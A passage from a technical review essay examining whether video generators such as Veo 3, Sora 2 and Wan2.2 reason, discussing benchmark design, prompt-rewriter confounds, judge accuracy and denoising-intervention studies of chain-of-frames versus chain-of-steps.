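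If Kang and colleagues are right, the problem affects negative results more than positive ones. When a model switches to another route, a step will look unimportant even if the model normally relies on it. The same switch would not explain why patching changed the answer in the way Kudo and colleagues predicted. Claims that answers don't depend on the trace therefore need support from methods that leave the trace undisturbed. Probes do this, but they cannot show what the model uses.

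## Video models judged by the videos they produce

Outside researchers usually can't read the activations of the leading video generators or change a video partway through its generation, so most research on whether these systems reason has relied on finished videos. A researcher supplies a picture of a puzzle, asks for a video of the solution and checks the result. This is like testing a language model by its final answers, except that the video also shows the supposed steps towards the answer.

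### What Veo 3 could do without training

*Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (Wiedemer, Li and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, started this line of work. It analysed 18,384 videos from the company's own generators, Veo 2 and Veo 3. For each video, the generator received a written instruction and a picture, which became the first frame, and returned eight seconds of video, or 192 frames.

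The team used Veo 3 to generate 12 videos for each of 62 tasks and judged the results by eye. The tasks ranged from sharpening a blurred photograph to rolling a burrito, and nobody had trained Veo on them specifically. The team treats any success rate above zero as a sign that the model has the ability. This standard is easy to meet by chance, because if a task has four plausible outcomes, one of them correct, a generator that picks at random will succeed at least once in 12 attempts 97% of the time.

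Seven further tasks had numerical scores, and the team counts three of them as reasoning: mazes, symmetry and visual analogies. In the mazes, a red circle had to slide along a white path to a green circle, and a program checked that it crossed no walls. On 5-by-5 grids, Veo 3 solved 78% of mazes within ten attempts and Veo 2 solved 14%. Veo 2 failed mostly because it made illegal moves early in the video. Allowing ten attempts makes a large difference, because Veo 3 could reach 78% even if a single attempt succeeded only about 14% of the time on average.

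The other two tasks gave mixed results. Veo 3 was much better than Veo 2 at completing a symmetrical pattern, but its success rate on a single attempt depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. The gap between the best and worst wordings was 40 percentage points for familiar shapes and 64 for random patterns. In the analogies, Veo 3 could apply a change of colour or size to a new object, but it did worse than guessing on reflections and rotations.

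Wiedemer and colleagues argue that such scores are a lower bound, because a better prompt might bring out more ability. This is a fair point about prompts, but counting the best of ten attempts, and for some tasks the best frame of a video, biases the scores upward.

### Where "chain-of-frames" came from

The same paper introduced the term chain-of-frames. It argues, in a few sentences, that a generated video changes a scene frame by frame, much as a language model writes a chain of thought. Since chains of thought helped language models with reasoning problems, chains of frames "might" do the same for video models. The paper's highlighted summary omits the "might" and states that a chain-of-frames "enables video models to reason across time and space".

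No experiment in the study tested this. The team did not remove or alter frames, or examine whether early frames took shape before later ones. The analogy also does not account for joint denoising, in which the model refines all the frames together instead of finishing one before starting the next.

Other researchers soon took the analogy literally. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?*, wrote that each generated frame builds on the last. That reasonably describes systems that stream a video in order, but not models that denoise all the frames together.

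In one of DeepMind's own comparisons, Google's image editor, Nano Banana, matched or beat Veo 3 on rectangular mazes, although it returns only a single picture. This is evidence that solving a maze doesn't require generating a series of frames. Nano Banana failed on every irregular maze, however, and DeepMind takes this as evidence for the advantages of working step by step in a visual medium. But the two systems differ in much more than the number of pictures they produce, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the frames.

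Later training results support the same point more strongly. In *ViGoR-Bench*, Han, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen-Image-Edit, an open image editor, on 10,000 mazes of 8 by 8 cells, first with worked solutions and then with reinforcement learning. Its success rate on smaller mazes rose from 2% to 97%. An image editor has no frames to reason across, but it does have denoising steps, so this result leaves the chain-of-steps hypothesis open.

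A proper test of *gain* would give the same model the same puzzles with and without intermediate pictures. Han and colleagues came close with three image generators. They had a language model break each task into stages, which the image generator drew in turn. The share of correct final pictures rose from 13% to 20% for OpenAI's GPT-image-1 and from 16% to 22% for Nano Banana. For the stronger Nano Banana Pro, it fell from 46% to 40%, perhaps because small drawing errors accumulated. The improvements may be due to the language model's planning.

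### Solutions written by the prompt rewriter

That problem affects video generators too, because many of them pass the user's request through a prompt rewriter. Veo does this, and Wiedemer and colleagues acknowledge that for some tasks, such as Sudoku, the solution probably came from the rewriter instead of the video model. They treated the rewriter and the video model as one system.

In a check of the more important results, Gemini 2.5 Pro alone could not reliably solve the mazes, the symmetry puzzles or a robot navigation task from the input pictures. This makes it unlikely that a similar language model solved those three tasks for Veo. A language model could still have helped in part, for example by stating the rule more clearly, and the check doesn't cover the other tasks.

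The effect is strongest on problems stated in words. *Thinking with Video* (Tong, Mou and colleagues, 2025) tested Sora 2, OpenAI's video generator, on standard benchmarks for language models. Given the problem in the first frame, Sora 2 had to generate a video of someone writing out the solution, with a soundtrack stating the answer. GPT-4o graded the soundtrack and the last frame separately.

On GSM8K, the spoken answer was right 98.9% of the time, the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro, and on harder problems from MATH it was right 92% of the time. The answer written in the last frame was right less often, at 75.7% and 67%, which the team attributes to trouble drawing legible text.

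The written working was much worse than the answers, so the answers did not come from it. Of 115 videos in which both the speech and the last frame were right, only 16 showed a completely correct solution. In 50 of the 115, the writing was unreadable or its logic was wrong.

Tong and colleagues first had language models rewrite the problems with different numbers, to check whether Sora 2 had memorised the originals. Accuracy stayed about the same, and they concluded that the performance came from Sora 2's "inherent ability". But a language model hidden inside the system would also pass this test.

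The researchers could not switch off any prompt rewriter in Sora 2, so they used Wan 2.5, a video generator that lets users switch its rewriter off. MMMU, in the table below, is similar to MMLU, but its exam questions include images.

| Test | Rewriter off, last frame | Rewriter off, speech | Rewriter on, last frame | Rewriter on, speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0% | 0% | 78.4% | 31.9% |
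| MMLU | 0% | 0% | 74.1% | 50.0% |
| MMMU | 2.0% | 0% | 47.0% | 14.0% |

It is unlikely that the video model worked out the answers and scored zero only because it couldn't write them down. With the rewriter on, the same model wrote correct answers to most of the GSM8K problems, after the rewriter had turned each problem into a set of solution steps for it to draw.

The same explanation is still an inference for Sora 2. It would account for nearly perfect answers alongside illegible working, because a video model that receives a finished solution only has to copy it, and may copy it badly. Tong and colleagues think the rewriter is the likely source of Sora 2's ability on these problems, although their title and abstract present the results as evidence that video generation is a new way to reason.

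Which part of the system found the answer matters a great deal for claims about reasoning in video, though not to a user who only wants the answer. In the terms used for language models, *gain* from the frames is close to zero if the answer existed before the first denoising step. The paper's later tests also include image generators, and one of these, Seedream 4.5, solved every problem in a small sample from GSM8K with a single picture for each.

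### Puzzles that are hard to put into words

A rewriter explains much less of the performance on visual puzzles. The best evidence comes from 1,050 multiple-choice geometry puzzles that Tong and colleagues designed to be solved by eye. Each puzzle had five options, so guessing would score about 20%. Sora 2 had to mark the right option in the picture and also say it aloud. The team determined the drawn answer by majority vote over frames sampled from the whole video, because Sora 2's videos sometimes end in colour bars or a black screen.

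| Puzzle | Sora 2, drawn | Sora 2, spoken | Best of three language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where two rays meet | 88% | 22% | 22% |
| Which arc continues another | 68% | 12% | 20% |
| Midpoint | 64% | 22% | 66% |
| Centre of a circle | 70% | 58% | 62% |
| Orthocentre of a triangle | 26% | 32% | 32% |
| All 21 types | 40.2% | 28.0% | 35.1% |

The first two rows are hard to explain by a rewriter. If a language model had solved the puzzle and put the answer into the prompt, the answer should have appeared in Sora 2's speech as well as in its drawing. But the spoken answers were close to chance, as were the answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the video model must have produced the solution itself. On the word problems, by contrast, the spoken answers were better than the drawn ones.

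It is less clear whether this is reasoning. To find where two rays meet, a generator only has to extend two straight lines, and it may have learned to do that from the many videos that contain straight lines. Finding a triangle's orthocentre takes more work, because it is the point where three lines cross, each drawn from a corner at right angles to the opposite side. Sora 2's drawings did little better than guessing on that task.

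Mazes require a longer chain of choices. Sora 2 had to draw a red line between two dots, and a program checked the last frame for gaps in the line and contact with the walls. Sora 2 solved 20 of 50 square mazes but none of 50 hexagonal and none of 50 circular ones. The three language models solved no mazes, which again makes the rewriter an unlikely source of Sora 2's solutions. But the same method solves a maze whatever the shape of its cells, so Sora 2's failure on every hexagonal and circular maze is evidence against *procedure*.

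Results also depend on how an experimenter presents a maze. In a smaller version of this test, Veo 3.1 solved none of the mazes, although its predecessor had solved most of DeepMind's 5-by-5 mazes within ten attempts. DeepMind had asked the model to slide a circle through the maze instead of drawing a line. Because the two tests differ in so many ways, neither result measures how good Veo is at mazes in general.

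### Right endings after invalid frames

A score based on a video's last frame can account for the whole path of a drawn line, because the line stays visible, but it would miss a sliding circle that had passed through walls on the way. Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) set out in *VIPER* to measure how often such errors occur.

Veo 3.1 and Sora 2 each generated one video for each of 50 tasks, which were chosen from earlier benchmarks because the process mattered in them. Veo 3.1 succeeded on 66% of the tasks and Sora 2 on 70% when judged by the last frame, but on 30% and 24% when judged by the whole video. In more than half of the apparent successes, something had gone wrong before the end. In one example an extra book appeared, and in another the path took a wrong route.

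The team calls this "outcome-hacking", a term that suggests gaming a test. The measurements show only that videos often have both a right ending and invalid frames, and nothing in these experiments rewarded the models for right endings.

The full benchmark has 309 items in 16 tasks, such as rolling a die along a path, finding a checkmate in one move and solving a mathematical problem on a whiteboard. Its metric, process-outcome consistency, samples frames at a rate of r per second and combines two conditions:

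POC@r = 1 if at least one sampled frame reaches the goal and every sampled frame obeys the constraints; otherwise 0

Suppose a circle reaches the exit of a maze in the seventh of eight sampled frames but overlaps a wall in the third. The video meets the first condition but not the second, so it scores 0. The table gives the average scores for five generators at one frame per second.

| Generator | Goal reached in some frame | Goal reached and every frame valid | Goal reached with an invalid frame |
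|---|---|---|---|
| Sora 2 | 47.0% | 23.3% | 23.7% |
| Veo 3.1 | 56.1% | 20.3% | 35.8% |
| Wan 2.6 | 42.6% | 18.6% | 24.0% |
| Seedance 1.5 | 41.1% | 9.5% | 31.6% |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 27.5% | 8.1% | 19.4% |

(The paper's introduction gives about 30% for the best valid scores and about 20% for the rate of right endings with invalid frames. Both figures are more favourable than its own results.)

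Sora 2's lead in this table probably reflects its rewriter more than its videos. The overall score averages six kinds of task, and on problems with text Sora 2 scored 58.3%, Veo 3.1 scored 13.3%, and the other models scored 0%. Without that category, Veo 3.1 would lead Sora 2 by 21.7% to 16.3%.

The scores also depend on how many frames the judge sees. A single error fails the whole attempt, as in Apple's Tower of Hanoi test, and each additional frame gives the judge another chance to find one. When the team doubled the rate to two frames per second, Veo 3.1 fell from 20.3% to 15.4% and Sora 2 from 23.3% to 21.9%. At one frame every two seconds, both scored about 28%.

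Some of these errors have little to do with reasoning. A checkmate in one move takes a second or two to show, but the generator has to fill a fixed length of video, so it often goes on moving pieces after the game is over. Generators also change backgrounds, add objects and garble text, so a video can fail because the model couldn't keep the picture consistent.

Other errors may occur because the prompt doesn't state the rules. When Li and colleagues added the constraints to Veo 3.1's prompt, its score on mazes, Sudoku and board games rose from 20.0% to 31.3%. But its overall score rose only from 20.3% to 22.7%, and its score on planning tasks fell.

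### Models as judges

GPT-5 judged the VIPER videos, so the scores depend on how accurate its verdicts are. They matched those of human experts about 60% of the time when it had only the basic inputs, and generally more than 90% of the time when it also had a detailed marking scheme for each task. Because most videos fail this test, a judge can often agree with the experts without being able to tell valid videos from invalid ones. If 20% of the videos are valid, a judge that failed every video would still agree with the experts 80% of the time. The published agreement rates don't show whether GPT-5 more often passes bad videos or fails good ones.

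Other benchmarks also depend on a judge. Guo and colleagues' MME-CoF benchmark has 59 prompts in 12 categories, from counting objects to reading medical images. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated each video from 0 to 4 on five scales. Every generator averaged below 2, and Sora 2 came first with 1.72. Its videos scored 2.32 for visual stability and only 0.59 for following the instructions.

The team concludes that the models' behaviour is mostly "pattern replay rather than genuine reasoning". Low scores can't support that distinction, because a model would score low whether it worked out the right path but drew it badly or replayed a familiar clip. The examples are more informative. Veo 3 could follow a short path with few branches, but it failed almost every time on a long one with many. When asked to show how to handle a cucumber, it generated a new one instead of using the one in the picture.

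*RULER-Bench* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a video shows what follows from a rule that the prompt doesn't mention. For example, if someone drops sodium into a phenolphthalein solution, the liquid should bubble and turn red. Veo 3.1 got this right and had the best overall score of ten generators, but it followed the relevant rules only 48.87% of the time. OpenAI's o3 marked the videos, and its marks matched people's on 85% of the questions they checked. Many of these items test whether a model knows the outcome more than whether it can work it out, and a prompt rewriter with some knowledge of chemistry could supply the outcome.

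ViGoR-Bench, from March 2026, scores the process and the result separately. Sora 2 Pro scored 34.8 out of 100 for the accuracy of its reasoning process, but only 10.1% of its final frames were correct solutions. For Veo 3, the figures were 31.9 and 8.4%. Han and colleagues call this an "illusion of reasoning".

ViGoR-Bench and VIPER measure different things, which may be why their results seem to conflict: in VIPER, the endings were better than the process. ViGoR-Bench gives partial credit for progress during the video but none for a final frame that is almost right, so its process and result scores are not on the same scale. It also checks only the last frame for the solution, while VIPER counts a solution in any sampled frame. Sora 2 tends to end its videos on colour bars or a black screen, which may explain part of the gap. Its videos scored 85.5 out of 100 for visual quality overall,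 yet only 20% of the final frames passed the visual quality check. The judge, again Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed with human experts 73% of the time on the process and 79% on the result.

Another ViGoR-Bench result is better evidence of whether the models follow a procedure. Success fell sharply as mazes and jigsaw puzzles grew, but in Sudoku it was highest for grids of intermediate size and lower for both larger and smaller ones. A solver that applied the rules of Sudoku should find the smallest grids easiest. Han and colleagues suspect that the standard sizes are more common in the training data, which would suggest that the models rely on familiarity with particular layouts.

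### What an invalid frame rules out

An invalid frame can mean quite different things, depending on what the system had to work out to reach the ending.

| Video | What the right ending required | What the invalid frames count against |
|---|---|---|
| A circle passes through a wall and stops at the marked exit | Nothing, because the exit was visible from the start | Any claim that the system solved the maze in this attempt |
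| Garbled working leads to the right number | The solution to the problem | Reasoning in the frames, but not in the network or the rewriter |
| A piece gives checkmate, then other pieces move | The right move | Neither, since the error came after the solution |
| A die changes its faces while rolling to the right square | Only the position of the square | The answer itself, because the task was to show the roll |

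VIPER's average combines all these cases. In the first, a model can reach the right ending without solving the problem, so judging the whole video corrects an inflated score. In the second, some part of the system did solve the problem, and the invalid frames show only that the solution did not come from the visible steps. Similarly, the maze models of Valmeekam and colleagues often gave a correct route after an invalid search.

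A faulty middle and a correct ending are unsurprising from a generator that denoises all frames together. The user's picture fixes the first frame and the prompt often describes the last, so the frames between them may be the least certain part of the video. If each frame built on the one before, a video could reach a correct ending after an invalid frame only through luck, a later correction or some process that the frames don't show. VIPER's results are therefore some evidence against chain-of-frames. They are almost no evidence about chain-of-steps, because a network could work out a solution over successive denoising steps and still render some frames badly.

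Both hypotheses allow for a circle that follows the correct path in all 192 frames, so even perfect videos would not show which hypothesis is correct. To find out, researchers need an open model whose unfinished video they can inspect and disturb between denoising steps.

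## Video models judged by disturbing the generation process

*Demystifying Video Reasoning* proposed the chain-of-steps hypothesis after experiments of this kind. The team inspected the model's estimate of the clean video at each denoising step, replaced parts of the unfinished video with noise, and swapped activations between runs. Most of the results come from VBVR-Wan2.2, a version of the open video generator Wan2.2 further trained on VBVR, a large collection of videos showing solutions to visual puzzles.

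Because of that training, the paper's description of the behaviour as "emergent" needs qualification. The training raised Wan2.2's score from 0.371 to 0.685 on the benchmark that accompanies VBVR, where people score 0.974. The score on tasks outside the training domain also rose, from 0.329 to 0.610, so the model learned something more general than the tasks it had seen. The training videos showed the model what solutions look like but did not teach it how to divide the work among denoising steps.

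### Several solutions in one estimate

To train a generator like Wan2.2, a program mixes a finished video x₀ with random noise ε:

xₜ = (1 − t)x₀ + tε

At t = 1 the mixture is pure noise, and at t = 0 it is the finished video. The network learns to predict the difference ε − x₀. If its prediction v were exactly right, subtracting t times v from the mixture would leave x₀, so the clean-video estimate is

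x̂₀ = xₜ − t·v

Early in generation the estimate is blurred, but often clear enough to show what is taking shape. In one maze, the early estimates showed a robot on both the upper and lower routes, and then the one on the upper route faded. In a game of tic-tac-toe, several squares lit up before only one remained. In a task to continue a pattern of large, medium and small circles, circles of different sizes appeared on top of one another.

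The team inspected 200 examples by hand and found competing or overlapping solutions in 72% of them. The rest were mostly simpler tasks in which the estimate went straight to one solution. The team compares the process to breadth-first search, which explores all branches of a problem in parallel, and says the model prunes the wrong branches as it removes noise.

### Two faint routes without a search

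Training penalises the network by the square of its error, and this alone can produce the same pictures. Suppose a maze has two equally good routes, and a certain pixel is red (1) if the dot takes the upper route and white (0) if it takes the lower one. If the network predicts 1, its squared error is 0 half the time and 1 half the time, or 0.5 on average. If it predicts 0.5, the error is 0.25 every time. The best prediction is therefore the average of the possible videos, weighted by their probabilities:

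x̂₀ = p·A + (1 − p)·B

Here A and B are the two finished videos and p is the probability of A given the noisy video so far. At the start p is about one half, so both routes appear at half strength. The network has not compared the routes or tried either one.

One of the routes will also take over without any comparison. To see how, reduce the video to a single number, +1 for the upper route and −1 for the lower. By the rules of probability, the odds of the upper route are

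p ÷ (1 − p) = exp(2(1 − t)xₜ ÷ t²)

If the noisy number is 0.5 at t = 0.9, the upper route has a probability of 53%. As denoising continues, this rises to about 84% at t = 0.5 and 97% at t = 0.4. The random noise at the start made the upper route slightly more likely, and each step increased its probability. In a real video, the routes differ in thousands of numbers and each adds a little evidence, so one route can become nearly certain while the video is still almost all noise.

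The networks in real generators only approximate this average, and most generators use "guidance", which runs the network with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference. If the upper route has a weight of 0.5 without the prompt and 0.6 with it, a guidance scale of 3.5 gives 0.5 + 3.5 × 0.1 = 0.85. Guidance can therefore make a route look settled when the network's own prediction is still close to even. The faint routes in a guided estimate don't directly show probabilities, but they can still appear without the model searching.

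*Demystifying Video Reasoning* anticipates part of this objection, arguing that ordinary blur and ghosting have no clear meaning, whereas the early candidates are coherent and fit the task. It also counted the distinct candidates visible at each step and found considerably more in VBVR-Wan2.2 than in general video generators. Neither point rules out averaging. Averaging two sensible routes produces a picture that shows both, and a model trained on many solved puzzles can better predict which endings are possible, so its average should contain more of them.

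Some of the paper's examples are harder to explain this way, because only one of the candidates was right. In one, the early estimate marked two shapes as possible diamonds, and the wrong one faded. In another, the estimate first showed the wrong number of cubes in a rotated object, then the right number. The first frame contains all the information needed to reject the wrong candidates, so an ideal network would give them no weight at any step. If wrong candidates reliably disappear over the steps, the later passes must be doing something that the first pass could not, as the chain-of-steps hypothesis requires. But the network may just be more accurate at lower noise levels, and a few selected examples can't show how often it settles on the right candidate.

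### Noise in a step and noise in a frame

To test whether the solution depends more on the denoising steps or on the frames, the team replaced parts of the unfinished video with random noise, either all frames at a single denoising step or a single frame at every step. Replacing all frames at one step reduced the benchmark score from 0.685 to below 0.3, a much larger drop than replacing one frame at every step.

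The team takes this as confirmation that the reasoning proceeds along the steps. But the two disturbances differ greatly in size, as the team acknowledges in a figure caption. Noise in every frame erases everything the process has built up so far, while noise in one frame leaves the others intact. The replacement is also pure noise, even at a stage where the network normally receives a partly clean video, and only the remaining steps can remove it. The same treatment would probably ruin a video of waves on a beach, which contains no puzzle. Without such a control, the drop shows only that the generator depends on its unfinished video.

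The small effect of noise in one frame is more informative. If the model worked out each frame from the one before, losing a frame should have harmed every frame after it. The team explains that the network can fill the gap from neighbouring frames. The result counts against a strict form of chain-of-frames, but only moderately, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical and the network could skip over a missing one. Erasing a long stretch in the middle of the route would be a harder test.

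The team also measured how much the network's internal representations diverged after noise was added at different steps. Sensitivity peaked around steps 20 to 30 of 50, and the team concludes that the model has by then narrowed its options to a nearly final answer. The peak does not establish when that narrowing happened, because sensitivity also depends on how hard the lost work is to redo. After noise at step 3, the model has 47 steps left to find a route again, so it may be able to replace even a route it had already settled on. Noise at step 25 leaves about half as many steps to recover, and it erases a route formed at step 5 as thoroughly as one formed at step 24.

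The team also tested the network's 40 layers individually. They ran the first denoising step on two versions of a scene with different objects, such as a cat and a bicycle, and copied one layer's activations from one run into the other. Swapping a single layer between about the 15th and the 35th could make the model pick out the other object, while swaps in the earliest and last layers seldom did. This shows where the choice of object forms within one pass. But picking out an object is not the same as solving a puzzle, and the experiment can't show what happens after the first step.

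In the other experiment, the team ran the model from three different random starts and averaged the activations of layers 20 to 29 at the first denoising step. The score rose from 0.685 to 0.716. They see this as support for their account, because averaging should preserve more candidate routes. But averaging could equally help by cancelling out the quirks of individual starts. The gain also varied with the number of starts. The score was 0.688 with two, 0.729 with four and 0.675 with six, which is below the score without averaging. For two other models, the gains on the same benchmark were only 0.01 to 0.02.

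### A route by the fifth step

A second study, *Video Models Reason Early* (Newman, Zhu and Russakovsky, 2026), tracked the same kind of estimate but reached a different conclusion about what happens in it. The study used Wan2.2, without the additional puzzle training, and HunyuanVideo-1.5. In its mazes, an elf has to walk across a grid to a gift without stepping into a frozen lake.

They divided each video into the cells of the grid and counted how much movement occurred in each cell over all frames. This gives a list of numbers m for every denoising step, which they compared with the list for the finished video:

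C = (m at step t · m at the end) ÷ (length of m at step t × length of m at the end)

The result, the cosine similarity, is 1 if the movement is distributed over the cells in the same proportions and 0 if no cell has movement in both. For Wan2.2 on 163 mazes of 4 by 4 cells, C averaged 0.93 at step 5 of 40. This is high, since videos from different random starts had a similarity of only about 0.32. It does not mean 93% of the routes were final, because two different routes can share most of their cells. The measure also ignores the order in which the elf visits the cells.

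Newman and colleagues call this "early plan commitment". The commitment happens earlier than the step count suggests, because the sampler takes many of its steps at high noise levels. With their setting, the usual schedule formula gives t ≈ 0.97 after five steps, so the unfinished video is still about 97% noise by weight.

They then disturbed the process more gently than the first team had. They took the clean-video estimate at a given step, added back the amount of noise appropriate to that step, and let the model continue. The new route differed from the old one by at most 25% on their measure, compared with 68% between different random starts. Even re-noising after the first step mostly preserved the route, and they infer that the initial noise largely determines it. Part of this stability comes from the method, since the re-noised video still contains the estimate. But the solution mostly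 survives when a disturbance keeps the estimate and the right noise level, which suggests that much of the damage in the first study came from erasing the whole video.

Both studies are evidence against frame-by-frame reasoning in these models. If a route is visible across the whole video after a few steps, the model did not finish the early frames before starting on the later ones. Newman and colleagues still use "chain-of-frames" for the general ability, but in their measurements the first and last frames settle together.

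The two studies differ on what the denoising steps contribute. In the first, the model explores alternatives and eliminates them up to the middle of the process. In the second, the route is nearly fixed after an eighth of the steps, and finding a different one requires starting from new noise. Some of the disagreement may come from the models and tasks, since the first study used more varied tasks and only its main model had trained on puzzle videos. Newman and colleagues also found that for larger mazes, inspecting the estimate at step 10 or 15 worked better than at step 5, which suggests that harder problems take longer to settle. The averaging account fits both sets of results, because it predicts that several faint routes appear at first and that the noise determines early which one remains.

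The elf's mistakes are hard to reconcile with a breadth-first search. In four "decoy" mazes, a single lake tile separated the elf from the gift, and the way around took four or five steps. A breadth-first search would find this detour almost at once, but only 6% of the videos succeeded. Most commonly, the elf failed by walking straight through the lake. In mazes that needed an eight-step detour, the gift often slid towards the elf instead. The model seems to start from the ending the prompt describes and produce a plausible way of getting there, whether or not it is legal.

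### The twelve-step limit and chained videos

Route length mattered far more than the number of lake tiles. On 8-by-8 grids, success had a correlation of −0.81 with route length and close to zero with the share of lake tiles. Wan2.2 reliably solved routes of up to nine steps, but its success rate fell below 10% on routes of 13 or more.

This may be because the videos last only five seconds. Newman and colleagues suspect that the elf runs out of time, and in many failures on small grids it followed a valid route and stopped before the end. The result also resembles the limit on serial computation that theory predicts for a language model without a trace, but the time limit is a simpler explanation.

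Their remedy was to chain videos. A program that knew the positions of the elf, the gift and the lakes inspected the early estimates from many random starts and completed the most promising ones. It then used the last frame of the best valid video as the first frame of the next, for up to three videos. On routes of 10 to 13 steps, this method raised the success rate from 7% with ordinary sampling to 67%, using three times as much computation. Selecting good starts without chaining reached only 16%. More single-video attempts would probably not have matched the chained result, because hardly any single video contained a complete solution.

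In a chain of videos, the frames carry the solution forward. Each video receives only the last frame of the one before it, so that frame serves the same purpose as "carry 1" in written addition. The chain also depends on an outside program to reject illegal moves, so it is a poor measure of what the video model can do alone.

### More denoising steps or more layers

Chain-of-steps would closely resemble chain-of-thought if extra denoising steps let a video model solve longer problems, as extra tokens do for a language model. *The Seriality Gap in Video Diffusion Models* (Diaz Chao, Preechakul and colleagues, 2026) tested this with simulated balls in a box. Given the first five frames, a model had to generate the rest of the video. With five balls, each collision affects later ones, so a longer video requires a longer chain of dependent results. A formula gives the position of a single ball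 at any time, however long the video is.

The team trained models with an architecture based on Wan2.1, an earlier version of Wan. To measure errors, they read the balls' positions and velocities from a generated frame, simulated five frames of motion and compared the result with the model's output. This avoids penalising a model repeatedly for one early mistake.

The joint denoising model's errors grew with video length when there were five balls but not when there was one, so length alone was not the problem. Errors fell as the number of denoising steps rose from 10 to about 50, but further increases, up to 200, gave no consistent improvement and did not stop errors from growing with video length. Adding layers helped more than widening them, up to about 30 layers. Generating the video in order, a few frames at a time, helped most and kept errors almost constant as the videos got longer.

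Diaz Chao and colleagues also offer a proof based on the same fact about averages. When the first frames determine everything that follows, only one finished video is possible, so the average of the possible videos is that video. An ideal network would therefore produce the complete answer in its first pass, at any noise level, and later steps could add nothing. But a network with a fixed number of layers can't compute arbitrarily long chains of collisions in one pass, assuming the standard conjectures about TC⁰ and P. So for long enough chains, no such network can be ideal, and adding denoising steps can't change that.

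The proof applies only to networks that make exact predictions, so it does not limit how much an imperfect network might gain by correcting itself over several steps. It also covers only problems with a single possible outcome, whereas a maze may have several. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence than the proof against unlimited gains from denoising. The training objective plausibly explains the result. The target at every noise level is the finished video, so training does not reward the network for storing a partial calculation for a later step.

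Reducing the number of steps harms performance. In *Hierarchical Denoising For Multi-Step Visual Reasoning*, a joint denoising model solved 60.0% of a set of puzzles with its full number of steps and 17.8% with one. This drop only weakly supports chain-of-steps, because a model that stops after one step outputs something close to the average of all possible videos, in which the dot is half on one route and half on another. That output would fail even if the network needed no further calculation to choose a route.

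Models adapted to generate in a few steps avoid some of this problem. *Demystifying Video Reasoning* combined its puzzle training with an adaptation that reduces generation from 50 steps to 4. The model kept most of its score, which fell from 0.685 to 0.605. The paper also halved the strength of the puzzle training to combine the two, which may account for part of the drop.

### What the frames contribute

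If the solution takes shape across all frames at once, the number of frames might seem irrelevant. The same team found that it matters. They had VBVR-Wan2.2 generate shorter videos than the roughly 100 frames it normally produces:

| Frames generated | Overall score |
|---|---|
| 1 (intermediate frames dropped after a few steps) | 0.581 |
| 5 | 0.619 |
| 9 | 0.632 |
| 17 | 0.663 |
| 33 | 0.685 |
| 65 | 0.675 |
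| About 100 | 0.685 |

The gain levels off at around 33 frames, although the paper gives the same figure for all three scores in that row, which may be a misprint. The team describes the frames as a scratchpad that stores visual information during computation. The frames may also give the model more positions at which to compute, as dots do for a language model. The model kept most of its score with a single output frame, and some of the loss with few frames may reflect an unfamiliar format, because it had trained on longer videos.

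Frames should matter more in a model that has to finish one before it starts the next. Two studies compared this "causal" generation with joint denoising, using the same open model, Wan2.2-5B, and reached opposite results. *ViDecide* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned the model to generate each stretch of video from the ones before and to stop by itself by drawing a red border around the picture. The other study proposed a hierarchical method that first generates a few widely spaced points in the video, deliberately leaves them partly noisy, and then fills in the gaps at five finer levels. The coarse levels are meant to keep several plans open until the finer ones make them definite.

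| Study and task | Joint | Causal | Hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Hierarchical Denoising*: mazes | 90.0% | 12.0% | 78.0% |
| *Hierarchical Denoising*: Sokoban | 90.0% | 40.0% | 78.3% |
| *Hierarchical Denoising*: average of six puzzles | 60.0% | 34.2% | 60.3% |
| Zhang and colleagues: Sokoban | 50.8% | 83.0% | 45.9% |
| Zhang and colleagues: FlowFree | 1.1% | 77.9% | 11.6% |
| Zhang and colleagues: robot moving blocks | 42.6% | 70.1% | 63.9% |

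(In Sokoban, a figure pushes boxes onto marked squares. In FlowFree, the solver connects dots of the same colour with paths that fill the board.)

Each team's own method performed best in its study. The causal models also differed, since the hierarchical study used a method designed for real-time streaming, while Zhang and colleagues built theirs for puzzles. Scoring probably explains some of the conflict too. Zhang and colleagues counted a video as a success only if every move was legal. When they checked only the final frame in Sokoban, joint denoising's success rate rose from 50.8% to 98.2%, while the causal model's barely changed, from 83.0% to 83.5%. In the joint model's videos, boxes had vanished and reappeared before the correct final frame.

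This difference is to be expected, because a causal model has to reach the ending through the states it has already drawn, so an illegal state is more likely to stop it from getting there. However, a causal model cannot go back and correct an early mistake, which the hierarchical team gives as the reason for its causal model's failures in mazes.

The causal model also did better on unfamiliar puzzles. After training on Sokoban puzzles with up to three boxes, it solved 51% of those with four and 37% of those with five, while the joint model solved 0% and 2%. This is some evidence for *procedure*, since the same rules of movement carried over to longer problems. In a new arrangement of robot blocks, however, the version that generates one compressed frame at a time solved only 4%, while a version that generates eight together solved 36%.

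After training, every method in the study, including joint denoising, solved more than 98% of the mazes, although a typical solution took more than 40 moves. The twelve-step limit of untrained Wan2.2 therefore does not apply to joint denoising in general. Zhang and colleagues left mazes out of their main comparison because drawing a path, unlike pushing boxes, does not require a model to track a changing state. Most research on the mechanism has used mazes, so its conclusions may not extend to puzzles where each move changes what is possible next.

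Even in causal models, denoising steps matter within each stretch of video. Zhang and colleagues moved more of the training to high noise levels, where the next state is barely visible and the network has to infer it. This raised success from 2.6% to 73.9% on the robot tasks and from 68.4% to 83.0% on Sokoban, which agrees with the finding that what happens in a video is settled early in denoising. Increasing the number of steps from 5 to 20 left their model's accuracy roughly unchanged. The same increase raised the joint model's score only from 41% to 44% on a sample of Sokoban puzzles, but from 52.5% to 69.2% on the visually richer robot videos. The additional steps seem to have improved image quality more than planning.

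Where a video model forms its solution depends on how it generates video. In a joint model, the solution forms across all frames, mostly during the first steps and possibly within the layers of a few passes. In a causal or chained model, finished frames carry results from one stage to the next. A hierarchical model does some of both. Researchers have traced how solutions form in Wan2.2, but nobody has yet done the same for a hierarchical model.

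### Experiments that could settle the question

Comparing steps with frames requires disturbances of equal size. An experimenter could take the model's estimate of the clean video at step 10, blank out the route in every frame or only in the middle third of the frames, add back the right amount of noise, and let the model continue. Doing the same to ordinary videos would show how much of the damage is unrelated to puzzles.

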